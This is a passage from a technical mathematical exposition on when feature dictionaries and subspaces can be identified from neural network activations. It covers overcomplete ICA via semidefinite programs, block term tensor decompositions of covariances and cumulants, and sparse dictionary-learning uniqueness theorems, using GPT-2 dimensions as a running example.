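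Wang and Seigal also recover the dictionary from data. They decompose the fourth cumulants of $x$ to find the non-Gaussian directions, then search the span of those directions' outer products and the covariance for one more rank-one matrix, which gives the Gaussian direction. With exact cumulants and dimensions from 6 to 9, the average error over 1,000 random dictionaries per setting was low up to the predicted limit on the number of sources and rose beyond it. On 7-by-7 image patches, they ran the method with 114 sources on each half of the data, and the two estimates of the Gaussian direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

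### Searching for rank-one matrices

*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that uses the matrices $d_j d_j^\top$ of all the sources. More than $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions cannot be linearly independent, but these matrices can be if there are at most $d(d+1)/2$ of them, so the method can handle at most that many sources. The algorithm first estimates the span of the matrices and then finds the rank-one matrices inside it.

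To estimate the span, it computes covariances of $x$ after giving each activation a weight proportional to $e^{t^\top x}$, for a vector $t$ drawn at random:

$$C_x(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x x^\top e^{t^\top x}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{t^\top x}]} - \mu_t \mu_t^\top, \qquad \mu_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\, e^{t^\top x}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{t^\top x}]} .$$

Since $t^\top x = \sum_j (t^\top d_j) z_j$, the weight is a product with one factor per source, and independent sources remain independent under it. Their reweighted covariance is diagonal, so

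$$C_x(t) = \sum_j \omega_j(t)\, d_j d_j^\top ,$$

where $\omega_j(t)$ is the reweighted variance of source $j$. Each $t$ gives a different mixture of the same $m$ matrices, and with more than $m$ choices of $t$ the results $H_1, \dots, H_r$ span all of them. For a Gaussian source, the reweighting shifts the mean but leaves the variance alone, so its matrix always enters with the same weight.

To find one atom, the algorithm draws a matrix $G$ and solves a semidefinite program (SDP), a linear optimisation over matrices without negative eigenvalues:

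$$\max_B\ \langle G, B \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \in \mathrm{span}\{H_1, \dots, H_r\}, \quad \mathrm{tr}(B) = 1, \quad B \succeq 0 .$$

Here $\langle G, B \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A linear function over a bounded convex set reaches its maximum at a corner, and Podosinnikova and colleagues show that every $d_j d_j^\top$ is a corner of this set. If the solution is one of these corners, its leading eigenvector is the atom $d_j$. If the set has other corners, the program may return one of those instead. For noisy data, Podosinnikova and colleagues replace the span constraint with a penalty.

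Different choices of $G$ lead to different atoms. The algorithm solves the program many times, clusters the solutions and keeps the tight clusters. It then excludes the atoms it has found from the search space and looks for the rest. A badly estimated atom can make the later estimates inaccurate.

The number of atoms the program can handle is only partly settled. Given the exact span, it succeeded in every trial up to about $d^2/4$ atoms, in tests with 10 to 50 dimensions and 50 random problems per setting. Podosinnikova and colleagues conjecture that this is the true limit. They prove only that, for random directions and large $d$, the program recovers an atom with high probability if the number of atoms $m$ is less than $(2 - \varepsilon)\, d \log d$, where $\varepsilon$ is any positive constant. At $d = 768$, the conjectured limit would be 147,456 atoms. The proved bound would be roughly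 10,200, less than half the size of the GPT-2 dictionary, though the proof covers only sufficiently large $d$, which may not include 768.

The tests on samples were small. With 30 uniformly distributed sources in 15 dimensions and up to 210,000 observations, the method did slightly better than FOOBI, an older algorithm that uses fourth cumulants. The sources matched the model exactly and outnumbered the dimensions by two to one instead of 32 to one. The method also estimated 150 directions from 6.76 million image patches of 49 pixels in about two hours on a laptop, but nobody knows the correct directions for real images.

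Its memory grows as $r d^2$, which for GPT-2 means storing more than $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ numbers. That is large but feasible, whereas the corresponding formula for FOOBI gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$. Neither figure includes the computation needed to solve the program at least once for each of 24,576 atoms.

### How much data identification takes

Identifiability assumes that the exact distribution of $x$ is known, and a finite sample may determine much less. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study this problem with $q$ directions at equal angles in a plane. They assume that the number of sources, their common distribution and the spacing are known, so only the rotation of the whole arrangement is unknown. With ten sources, the directions are 18 degrees apart, and the task is to find the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with probability at least 75%.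 A random guess succeeds half the time. By their lower bound, any method that reaches 75% for every rotation needs at least about 60 million observations.

The sources in this example are clearly non-Gaussian, but the excess kurtosis of $x$ is 0.6 in every direction. Because the sources are equally spaced, the low-order cumulants don't vary with angle, and for ten sources the first cumulant that depends on the rotation has order 20. The required sample size grows exponentially with $q$. Xiao and colleagues' bounds imply that each additional source eventually multiplies it by a factor between about 4.6 and 21.

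Ten dense sources in a plane are far more crowded than nearly orthogonal features in 768 dimensions, so these numbers do not transfer to language models. They do show that a proof of identifiability does not establish how many samples are needed, even when only one angle is unknown. Nearly Gaussian sources cause a similar problem in the complete case. *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis* (Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg, 2014) studies sources that approach a Gaussian as the sample grows. Its results suggest that if the non-Gaussian part shrinks as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, the data determine only $DD^\top$. Sparse features are far from Gaussian, but features active on most tokens might not be.

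### Mixtures of complete models

Semnani, Usevich and Robeva (2026), in *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models*, assume that each observation comes from one of several ICA models, each with its own invertible matrix, so the total number of directions can be large. They prove that for typical parameters the moments of $x$ up to order five determine all the matrices and the source moments, as long as the number of models stays below a bound that grows like $d^3/120$. For $d = 768$ that would be several million models, but there are more than two trillion distinct fifth-order moments to estimate.

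Each model has exactly $d$ independent sources, so every observation still has a complete dictionary. Sources from different models never occur together, which is a kind of dependence that ordinary ICA excludes. This setup does not describe superposition, where one token can combine features from anywhere in the dictionary. The theorem covers only typical parameters, and Semnani and colleagues show that identifiability fails if two of the matrices are triangular.

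### When sources depend on each other

All of the results for a single overcomplete dictionary assume that the sources are mutually independent. If two sources depend on each other, their reweighted covariance is generally not zero, and $C_x(t)$ gains a term proportional to $d_j d_k^\top + d_k d_j^\top$. Every dependent pair can add such a matrix to the span that the semidefinite program searches. For $d = 768$, the space of symmetric matrices has 295,296 dimensions, and 24,576 atoms account for at most 24,576 of them. Some 271,000 dependent pairs could fill the rest, and the span constraint would then exclude nothing. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs in the dictionary, and the features of text probably have many more dependences than that, even if they are only weak.

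When the dictionary is complete, directions can be recovered even if the sources are dependent in some ways. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) extends Comon's theorem to sources that are pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. Two features that occur together with random signs satisfy this condition. Nonnegative features that tend to occur together violate it, because seeing one raises the expected value of the other. The coordinates of a point distributed uniformly on a circle also satisfy the condition, but they do so for every rotation of the axes, so no theorem of this kind can identify a unique pair of directions for such a feature.

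If the dependence stays inside blocks, the method fails in a more informative way. The reweighted covariance of the sources is then block-diagonal, and

$$C_x(t) = \sum_g D_g\, C_g(t)\, D_g^\top ,$$

where $C_g(t)$ is the reweighted covariance of the coordinates in block $g$. As $t$ varies, these matrices can span all symmetric matrices on the block's subspace, which has $b_g(b_g+1)/2$ dimensions, or 21 for a block of width six. The search space then contains $vv^\top$ for every direction $v$ in the subspace, and each of these is a corner of the set over which the program optimises. For a weekday circle, the program could return any direction in the plane, and another $G$ would give another one. Each answer would lie in the right subspace, but the answers would form no tight clusters, and the algorithm has no step that collects them into a plane.

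## Recovering subspaces from moments with block term tensor decompositions

The semidefinite program breaks a plane into arbitrary directions because each of its solutions is a single atom. Block term decompositions use whole subspaces as their units. They apply to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a stack of matrices has three.

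Every tensor has a multilinear rank, with one number for each index. Fixing the second and third indices of a three-way tensor and letting the first vary gives a vector, and the first number is the dimension of the space spanned by all such vectors. The other two numbers are defined in the same way for the second and third indices. For a matrix, the two numbers are the column rank and the row rank, which are always equal, but the numbers of a three-way tensor can differ. For example, if $a$ is a nonzero vector and $E$ is a matrix of rank $L$, the tensor with entries $a_i E_{jk}$ has multilinear rank $(1, L, L)$.

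A block term decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of terms with low multilinear rank. Yang (2013), in *On Partial and Generic Uniqueness of Block Term Tensor Decompositions*, credits the concept to Lieven De Lathauwer and notes that it often has better uniqueness properties than a decomposition into rank-one terms. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On Uniqueness and Computation of the Decomposition of a Tensor*, give the example of a typical $3 \times 3 \times 5$ tensor built from five rank-one terms, which has exactly six decompositions into five such terms. If two of the terms share their first vector, they form one term of multilinear rank $(1,2,2)$, and the decomposition becomes unique. Matrices lack this uniqueness, since we can split a single covariance matrix into rank-two pieces in infinitely many ways.

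### Fourth cumulants of independent blocks

One statistic of activations with this structure is the fourth-order cumulant. For $x$ with mean zero, it is the four-way tensor with entries

$$\kappa(x)_{ijkl} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k x_l] - \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j]\mathbb{E}[x_k x_l] - \mathbb{E}[x_i x_k]\mathbb{E}[x_j x_l] - \mathbb{E}[x_i x_l]\mathbb{E}[x_j x_k] .$$

The matrices $C_Q(x)$ in Theis's algorithm are weighted sums of its slices. Cumulants of independent vectors add up, and a linear map acts on each index separately. If the blocks are independent and the noise is Gaussian, which contributes nothing, then

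$$\kappa(x)_{ijkl} = \sum_g \sum_{p,q,r,s} (D_g)_{ip}\,(D_g)_{jq}\,(D_g)_{kr}\,(D_g)_{ls}\;\kappa(z_g)_{pqrs} .$$

If we fix $j$, $k$ and $l$ in one block's term and vary $i$, we get a combination of the columns of $D_g$, which lies in the block's subspace. The same holds for the other three indices. With blocks of width $b$, the tensor $\kappa(x)$ is therefore a sum of terms of multilinear rank at most $(b,b,b,b)$. This derivation holds for any number of blocks.

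In the complete case, after whitening, the right rotation makes the whole cumulant tensor block-diagonal. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) shows that reordering groups or rotating the axes inside them preserves this form. *Beyond independent component analysis* proves that every symmetric tensor of order three or more is the cumulant of some distribution, so a decomposition method cannot assume that the small tensor $\kappa(z_g)$ has a special form.

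A circle shows what the fourth cumulant retains. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and then lies at a uniformly random angle on a circle of radius $t$. Its fourth cumulant along any unit direction in the plane is

$$\tfrac{3}{8}\, p\,(1 - 2p)\, t^4 ,$$

whatever the angle. Seven equally frequent, equally spaced weekdays give the same value, because their moments up to order six match those of the full circle. If the feature is active on exactly half the tokens, the value is zero and the plane leaves no trace. For any other share, three atoms in the plane, 60 degrees apart, reproduce the tensor exactly, and they still do so after we turn all three by any angle. A decomposition into single directions would therefore represent the circle by three atoms with arbitrary orientation, and only their span would be meaningful.

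The fourth cumulant can identify a very large number of single directions. *Contrastive independent component analysis* (2024), which decomposes the fourth cumulants of two datasets together, uses the fact that $r$ typical directions in $d$ dimensions have a unique decomposition if $r$ is below about $\binom{d+3}{4}/d$, or about 19 million for $d = 768$. For blocks, we can compare the number of unknowns with the number of equations. A block of width six has 4,572 parameters for its subspace and 126 for its small cumulant tensor, while $\kappa(x)$ has about $1.46 \times 10^{10}$ distinct entries. More than about 3.1 million blocks would therefore have more parameters than the tensor has entries. With fewer blocks, this count does not rule out a unique decomposition, but it does not prove one either.

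### Covariances from several contexts

Another route needs only covariances, but from many contexts. A context here is a set of tokens in which some features are more common than elsewhere, such as text in one language or on one subject. Suppose that different blocks are uncorrelated within each context, and that a change of context changes only how strong a block is and not the shape of its distribution. Block $g$ then has covariance $a_{ig}\Sigma_g$ in context $i$, and the covariance of the activations there is

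$$C_i = \sum_g a_{ig}\, E_g, \qquad E_g = D_g \Sigma_g D_g^\top .$$

Each $E_g$ has rank $L = b_g$, and its columns span the block's subspace. Stacking the matrices $C_1, \dots, C_I$ gives a $d \times d \times I$ tensor, to which each block contributes a term of multilinear rank $(L, L, 1)$. Domanov and De Lathauwer write this rank as $(1, L, L)$ because they put the context index first. The vector $(a_{1g}, \dots, a_{Ig})$ is the block's strength profile. For the circle, if we take $a_{ig}$ to be the share of tokens in context $i$ on which the feature is active, then $E_g$ is $t^2/2$ times the projection matrix onto the circle's plane.

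This method requires the groups to be uncorrelated, but not independent. Two circles whose angles are unrelated remain uncorrelated even if they are active on the same tokens, so text that mentions weekdays and months together is not a problem. Noise with the same covariance in every context is also harmless, because subtracting one context's covariance from all the others removes it, though this leaves one fewer context to use.

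The assumption about shape is more restrictive. A context that mentions mostly weekends stretches the covariance of the weekday plane in one direction, so the block no longer contributes a multiple of a fixed matrix. A feature with a nonzero mean when active also violates the assumption, unless its block has width one. If $m$ is that mean and $S$ is the second moment of the feature's coordinates on active tokens, its covariance is $pS - p^2 mm^\top$, which changes shape with $p$. Two features with nonzero means are also correlated if they tend to occur together. This correlation affects even features of width one if their coefficients always have the same sign, as those of sparse autoencoder latents do.

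Some pairs of blocks cannot be separated even when these assumptions hold. If several features occur only in French text and always in the same proportions, their profiles are multiples of one another, and their matrices merge into a single term of higher rank. Splitting the tokens at random is no better than having one context, because the resulting contexts all have the same strengths.

### Uniqueness when the blocks fit into the space

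For a complete dictionary, two contexts are enough. With $D$ square and invertible, the matrix

$$C_1 C_2^{-1} = D\; \mathrm{blockdiag}\!\left(\frac{a_{11}}{a_{21}} I,\; \frac{a_{12}}{a_{22}} I,\; \dots\right) D^{-1}$$

has one eigenvalue for each block, repeated as many times as the block is wide, and its eigenvectors span the block's subspace. This is the computation behind De Lathauwer's basic theorem, which Domanov and De Lathauwer restate. It requires that no two strength profiles be proportional and that all the atoms be linearly independent. It supplies the number and widths of the blocks as well as the subspaces, and Gaussian features are no obstacle, unlike in independent subspace analysis. But linear independence limits the total dimension of the blocks to $d$.

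De Lathauwer also proved a theorem that goes beyond this limit. For blocks of equal width, let $k'$ be the largest number such that any $k'$ blocks are linearly independent. If the $R$ strength profiles are linearly independent, which requires at least $R$ contexts, the covariance tensor has a unique decomposition when $R + 2k' \geq 2R + 2$, which simplifies to $R \leq 2k' - 2$. Typical blocks of width $b$ have $k' = \lfloor d/b \rfloor$, so their total dimension can approach $2d$. The theorem holds for every tensor that meets its conditions, not just typical ones, so it applies to covariances without further argument.

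Yang gives conditions for typical tensors, meaning all except a set of measure zero. For covariances, the conditions that guarantee uniqueness with more than two blocks again limit the total dimension to $d$. With only two blocks, uniqueness can hold even when the total exceeds $d$, as with two three-dimensional subspaces in five dimensions. Yang also claims a weaker result, that the number of decompositions is finite, under conditions that allow far more blocks. Essentially, the decomposition must have fewer parameters than the tensor has entries, and the number of blocks must be at most $\binom{J}{L}$, where $J$ is the smaller side of the matrices and $L$ the largest width.

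An example of Domanov and De Lathauwer contradicts this claim by showing that a favourable parameter count does not ensure even a finite number of decompositions. They add three typical terms of rank 3 to form a $2 \times 8 \times 7$ tensor. The decomposition has 111 parameters, the tensor has 112 entries, and $\binom{7}{3} = 35$ is well above three, yet they prove that at least a two-parameter family of decompositions exists. The family exists because, for each term, some linear combination of the two slices cancels it and leaves an $8 \times 7$ matrix of rank at most 6. A typical pair of slices has no such combination, and requiring one reduces the dimension of the set of possible tensors by one. Three such requirements leave at most 109 dimensions, at least two fewer than the number of parameters.

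### Planes in four dimensions

If there are at least as many contexts as blocks and the profiles are linearly independent, the matrices $C_i$ span the same space as $E_1, \dots, E_R$. Recovering the blocks then means finding the low-rank matrices in this space. By De Lathauwer's criterion, for which Yang gives a new proof, the decomposition for blocks of equal width $L$ is unique if and only if this space contains no matrices of rank $L$ or less except multiples of the $E_g$.

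For planes in four dimensions, each $E_r$ is a symmetric $4 \times 4$ matrix of rank 2. Near such a matrix, the rank stays 2 exactly when a certain symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix vanishes, which gives three equations. With three planes, a combination $c_1E_1 + c_2E_2 + c_3E_3$ has two free parameters, since its overall scale does not matter. Three equations in two unknowns usually have no solutions except those that the construction forces, which here are $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ themselves. The generalised trisecant lemma from algebraic geometry confirms this count for typical matrices. Three planes are therefore generically unique, even though their dimensions sum to six in a space of four.

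A fourth plane adds one more free parameter, giving three equations in three unknowns, so we expect a finite number of solutions. The set of symmetric $4 \times 4$ matrices of rank at most 2 has degree ten, so a typical family of this size contains ten such matrices, up to scale, over the complex numbers. Four of them are the true $E_g$ and six are spurious. Any four linearly independent matrices of the ten give a decomposition of the same covariances, so there are up to 210 decompositions. With five planes, the low-rank matrices form a curve, so there are infinitely many candidates.

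Positivity may remove the spurious solutions, because a covariance has real entries and no negative eigenvalues. Suppose that one spurious matrix $F = \sum_g c_g E_g$ passes this test. At least two of the weights $c_g$ must then be positive. With only one positive weight, $F$ would have a negative eigenvalue unless every other plane with a nonzero weight coincided with the plane of the positive one. If $F$ is to take the place of $E_1$ in the decomposition, $c_1$ must be positive, and another block $h$ with $c_h > 0$ gets the new strength

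$$a_{ih} - \frac{c_h}{c_1}\, a_{i1} .$$

This is negative in any context that contains block 1 but not block $h$, and strengths cannot be negative. So if, for every ordered pair of blocks, some context contains the first but not the second, no alternative can replace just one true matrix with a spurious one. The argument does not cover alternatives that replace several matrices at once. It also requires covariances from which no reference context has been subtracted, since differences of strengths can be negative.

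### The ceiling at 768 dimensions

The same count works in general. A symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has rank at most $L$ when a certain symmetric matrix of size $d - L$ is zero, which gives $\binom{d-L+1}{2}$ equations. Typical blocks are unique if there are at most this many of them. For blocks of width one the limit is $d(d-1)/2$, which Wang and Seigal also obtained for a dictionary with one Gaussian source. For blocks of width six in 768 dimensions it is $\binom{763}{2} = 290{,}703$.

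Domanov and De Lathauwer prove the corresponding theorem for matrices without symmetry. A typical $I \times J \times K$ tensor has a unique decomposition if $R \leq I$ and $R \leq (J-L)(K-L)$. The second bound does not apply to covariances, because they are symmetric. If it did, $J = K = 768$ and $L = 6$ would give 580,644 blocks. Domanov and De Lathauwer warn that constraints such as partial symmetry can invalidate the bound or improve it. Here symmetry lowers it, because low rank imposes fewer independent equations on a symmetric matrix.

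The table gives the largest number of width-six blocks at $d = 768$ that each condition allows, for typical blocks.

| Condition | Contexts | Blocks | Total dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Lathauwer, all atoms linearly independent | 2 | 128 | 768 |
| Yang, more than two blocks | 2 | 128 | 768 |
| De Lathauwer, any $k'$ blocks linearly independent | as many as blocks | 254 | 1,524 |
| Low-rank count for covariances | as many as blocks | 290,703 | 1,744,218 |

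Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 blocks for GPT-2 Small, far more than the first three conditions allow and far fewer than the last allows. But the blocks of a trained network may not be typical. An evenly occupied circle is a special case because it has the same variance in every direction of its plane, and two features that share a direction are another.

The last condition requires at least 4,096 contexts in which the strengths of the 4,096 blocks vary in linearly independent ways. Many fewer might be enough according to a parameter count, but the $2 \times 8 \times 7$ example shows that such a count can mislead when there are fewer contexts than blocks. Each block has 4,593 parameters for $E_g$ plus one strength per context, and each context supplies 295,296 distinct covariances, so the equations outnumber the unknowns once there are at least 65 contexts.

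If contexts also change the shapes of the blocks, the span of the covariances grows, because each block of width six can contribute 21 matrices, as it did under the reweighting of Podosinnikova and colleagues. The subspaces may still be recoverable as the sets of directions $v$ for which $vv^\top$ lies in the span. By a similar count, unwanted rank-one matrices should appear only when $21R$ exceeds $d(d-1)/2$, which allows about 14,000 blocks. This count is a heuristic, since the trisecant lemma requires randomly chosen points and the 21 matrices of one block are far from random relative to each other. For 4,096 blocks, the method would need 86,016 different covariance matrices.

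### What an algorithm can reach

A uniqueness theorem guarantees that the right low-rank matrices are the only ones in the span, but finding the lowest-rank matrices in a linear space is NP-hard in general. Domanov and De Lathauwer avoid the search by reducing the problem to eigenvalue computations, which also determine the number and widths of the blocks. For a covariance tensor, their idea is to find a vector $f$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ that is orthogonal to every block but one. Multiplying all the covariances by $f$ then removes the other blocks:

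$$C_i f = \sum_g a_{ig} E_g f = a_{ir} E_r f .$$

In each context $i$, $C_i f$ is a fixed vector times the strength of block $r$ in that context, so the matrix with columns $C_1 f, \dots, C_I f$ has rank one. The algorithm looks for all $f$ with this property by solving a system of quadratic equations as if it were linear, then sorts the solutions into blocks.

Such an $f$ exists only if the other blocks do not span the whole space. Their dimensions must add up to less than $d$, so the total can exceed $d$ by at most the width of the smallest block minus one. Three planes in five dimensions meet this condition because any two of them span only four dimensions, but three planes in four dimensions do not, although their decomposition is unique. For blocks of width six in 768 dimensions, the limit is 128 blocks, no more than a complete dictionary. Overcomplete independent component analysis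 has the same obstacle, since no linear readout can be zero on all the other features.

Within its range, the algorithm tolerates some noise. Domanov and De Lathauwer added random noise to 100 well-conditioned $3 \times 8 \times 8$ tensors with terms of rank 2, 3 and 4, so the ranks summed to nine in an eight-dimensional space. They gave the algorithm the number of terms and the sum of the ranks. It found the individual ranks in 63 cases at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, in 89 at 25 decibels and in all 100 at 35 decibels, where the signal has more than 3,000 times the power of the noise. They describe the algorithm as a proof of concept and leave numerical refinements to later work. The number of operations grows as $I^2J^2K^4 + K^6$. For 4,096 contexts in 768 dimensions, the first term is about $3 \times 10^{24}$, and there would be too many blocks for the method anyway.

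Fourth cumulants are larger objects. At $d = 768$, storing the $1.46 \times 10^{10}$ distinct entries takes about 58 gigabytes in single precision, roughly twelve times as much as the covariances of 4,096 contexts. Estimating them from the 300 million tokens on which Dalili and Mahdavi trained would take at least $4 \times 10^{18}$ multiplications. That is a large computation but not an impossible one. An algorithm can also avoid forming the tensor, because its product with a direction $u$ along three of the four indices has a short formula for centred data:

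$$\mathbb{E}[(u^\top x)^3 x] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top x)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top x)\, x] .$$

Each token then takes a small multiple of $d$ operations. The remaining difficulty is deciding which directions $u$ to try. A search over $u$ might not stop at the true blocks, because with thousands of overlapping blocks every direction picks up contributions from many of them.

### How much data the moments need

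Covariances are easier to estimate than fourth moments, but each context's covariance has to be estimated from only that context's share of the data. Splitting 300 million tokens into 4,096 contexts leaves about 73,000 tokens in each. If 20 of 4,096 blocks are active on each token, an average block is active about 360 times per context, so its measured strength would vary by about 5% between contexts by chance alone. Real differences between contexts have to exceed this chance variation in thousands of independent directions at once. The variation is larger for rare features, since a feature ten times rarer than average occurs only 36 times per context.

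For single directions, with ten sources in a plane, Xiao and colleagues give a lower bound of 60 million observations and an estimator that reaches the same accuracy with at most about 15 billion. The estimator multiplies each observation's angle by twice the number of sources and weights the observation by a function of its distance from the origin. Without the weights, contributions from different distances can cancel. The estimator uses the full known distribution. Low-order cumulants do not depend on the rotation, so a method built on covariances or fourth cumulants could not estimate the rotation from any number of samples.

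That arrangement is unusually symmetric, but crowding alone can also make models hard to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier construction by Anderson and colleagues (2014) that chooses sources from $4k^2$ random directions in $d$ dimensions and yields pairs of models whose distributions are exponentially close in $(k/\log k)^{1/d}$. In a plane, this quantity grows quickly with the number of directions, but at $d = 768$ it is hardly above one even for tens of thousands of directions. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect trouble at $d = 768$, but it also doesn't guarantee that some method will succeed there, because it only limits what any method can do.

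The theory of estimating subspaces is better developed for the case where each observation comes from only one of them. In *Learning Mixtures of Nonparametric and Convolutional Measures on Effectively Low-dimensional Affine Spaces*, Chakraborty and Nguyen (2026) study data near finitely many low-dimensional affine spaces, which are subspaces that may be shifted away from the origin. They prove that the minimal description of such a mixture is unique even if the spaces intersect. When the data in each space fill a convex polytope, they show that a Bayesian estimate of the polytopes converges at the usual parametric rate.

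The sum model fits this description only if we treat every possible support as a separate component, which is as impractical here as it was for clustering. The convergence rate also assumes a fixed ambient dimension. The uniqueness theorem requires each component to have a density within its own affine space, so that any subset of lower dimension has probability zero. Real weekday features would violate this because they lie on a circle, which has no area in its plane.

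## Recovering a dictionary from sparsity without independence

The methods so far all relied on statistical assumptions about the features, namely independent sources, independent blocks, or blocks that stay uncorrelated within each context. Features of text meet none of these requirements exactly. Sparse component analysis assumes only that each activation uses few atoms, at most $k$ out of $m$. The coefficients can have any distribution and can depend on each other. The problem is then the geometric one of finding which dictionaries can build every activation in the data from at most $k$ atoms.

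### Spans and their intersections

Activations with the same support $S$ all lie in the span of the atoms in $S$, $\mathrm{span}(D_S)$, which has at most $k$ dimensions. For example, with three atoms in three dimensions and two active at a time, activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane through the origin, and activations that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in the line through $d_1$, so their intersection gives the first atom up to scale. This intersection doesn't depend on how often the atoms are active or how their coefficients are correlated.

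With a fourth atom in the same space, the pairs of atoms span six planes. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 now also meets the plane of atoms 3 and 4 in a line that contains no atom. In four dimensions, two typical planes meet only at the origin, so this problem disappears. Whether the problem arises depends on the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. The spark condition requires the spark to exceed $2k$, so that any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, state the equivalent condition that two $k$-sparse codes producing the same activation must be equal.

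This form gives the intersections directly. If $v$ lies in both $\mathrm{span}(D_S)$ and $\mathrm{span}(D_{S'})$, it has one code supported in $S$ and another supported in $S'$. The two codes must be equal, so their common support lies in $S \cap S'$, and

$$\mathrm{span}(D_S) \cap \mathrm{span}(D_{S'}) = \mathrm{span}(D_{S \cap S'}) .$$

The spark condition requires $d \geq 2k$, and Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix with at least $2k$ rows satisfies it. The GPT-2 setting has 768 dimensions and 120 active coordinates, which is below the limit of 384, so a randomly chosen dictionary of 24,576 atoms would satisfy the condition. A trained dictionary might not. Any three atoms in one plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with a separate direction for each weekday around a circle has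 spark at most 3 and violates the condition for every $k \geq 2$. Checking the condition for a given dictionary is NP-hard.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies the spark condition to sparse autoencoders. By itself, this condition guarantees only that the code is unique when the dictionary is known. If only one support ever occurred, the data would determine its span but not the atoms inside it. Finding the atoms also requires a variety of supports, and Garfinkle and Hillar describe how much variety is needed. Under their singleton intersection property, the supports that contain atom $i$ have no other atom in common, so intersecting their spans leaves the line through $d_i$.

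Few supports are needed to recover the dictionary. If we arrange the $m$ atoms in a circle, the $m$ runs of $k$ neighbouring atoms are enough. If $m = k^2$, we can arrange the atoms in a square grid and use only the $2k$ rows and columns, because each row and column share exactly one atom. Garfinkle and Hillar also show that recovery is still possible when the spark condition fails only for combinations of supports that never occur. Their example has five orthogonal atoms and a sixth equal to the sum of the first, third and fifth. These four atoms are linearly dependent, so the condition fails for $k = 2$, but the dictionary is still recoverable if only neighbouring pairs in a cyclic order are active.

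### Ruling out every other dictionary

The activations are unlabeled, so we don't know in advance which of them share a support. An unrelated dictionary might build the same activations from $k$ atoms each, with entirely different supports. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved an early theorem that rules this out under three conditions. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ possible supports must have at least $k+1$ activations, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in total, and no $k$-dimensional subspace other than the true spans may contain $k+1$ activations. Cohen and Gillis (2018) object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this last condition comes close to assuming uniqueness.

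Hillar and Sommer removed it with a counting argument. Suppose that $k\binom{m}{k}$ activations have support $S$, with coefficients in general position, meaning that any $k$ of the activations are linearly independent. A competing dictionary $B$ with $m$ atoms has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports of size $k$, so at least $k$ of the activations must share one competing support $S'$. These $k$ activations span $\mathrm{span}(D_S)$ and lie in $\mathrm{span}(B_{S'})$, which has at most $k$ dimensions, so the two spans are equal.

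Repeating this for every support matches each span of $D$ with a span of $B$. The hard part of the proof is a lemma that such a matching forces $B$ to equal $D$ up to the order and scale of the atoms. The dictionary $B$ need not satisfy the spark condition, so any algorithm that reconstructs all the activations with $k$ atoms each has found the right dictionary.

The argument uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations, and the same set of codes works for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. If we fix the dictionary first and then draw the coefficients at random, $k+1$ activations per support suffice with probability one.

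Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noise. If the competing dictionary reproduces every activation up to an error $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, its atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The constant grows as the spans come closer to sharing extra directions, and no efficient way to compute it in general is known. With the cyclic family of supports, the number of activations needed falls to $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$. The binomial coefficient remains even though only $m$ supports occur, because the competing dictionary may use any support.

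Their theorem also covers a competing dictionary with too many atoms, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the surplus grows. In the cyclic family, each atom belongs to $k$ supports, and each surplus atom removes the guarantee for $k-1$ true atoms. With 24,576 true atoms and $k = 120$, a surplus of 206 leaves only 62 with a guarantee, so an analyst would have to know the number of features to within 1% to get any guarantee.

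### Complete dictionaries need far fewer activations

Pando Georgiev, Fabian Theis and Andrzej Cichocki stated a much stronger theorem for a complete dictionary with all but one atom active. Each set of $d-1$ atoms spans a hyperplane, a subspace of dimension $d-1$. They claimed that $d$ activations in general position on each of the $d$ hyperplanes make the dictionary unique.

Cohen and Gillis found a counterexample in three dimensions. It uses two unrelated dictionaries of three atoms. Each dictionary defines three planes, and every plane of one dictionary meets every plane of the other in a line. With one activation on each of these nine lines, every plane holds three activations, as the theorem requires, and both dictionaries explain each activation with two active atoms. Activations placed at random on the planes would almost never line up like this, and adding a tenth activation to any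 plane of the true dictionary removes the ambiguity. In $d$ dimensions, the same construction gives $d^3 - 2d^2$ activations that two dictionaries explain equally well.

Their own theorem uses hyperplanes instead of $k$-dimensional spans. An activation with $k$ active atoms lies on at least $d-k$ of the $d$ hyperplanes, one for each atom it doesn't use. Suppose that $n$ activations lie on one true hyperplane, that any $d-1$ of them are linearly independent, and that a competing dictionary lacks this hyperplane. Each competing hyperplane can then contain at most $d-2$ of the activations, because $d-1$ of them would make it equal to the true one. Counting pairs of an activation and a competing hyperplane that contains it gives

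$$n(d-k) \leq d(d-2) .$$

If $n$ exceeds $d(d-2)/(d-k)$, the competing dictionary must contain the hyperplane. Once all the hyperplanes are fixed, intersecting $d-1$ of them gives each atom. Because every activation counts toward several hyperplanes, the total number of activations needed is of order $d^3/(d-k)^2$, with no binomial coefficient.

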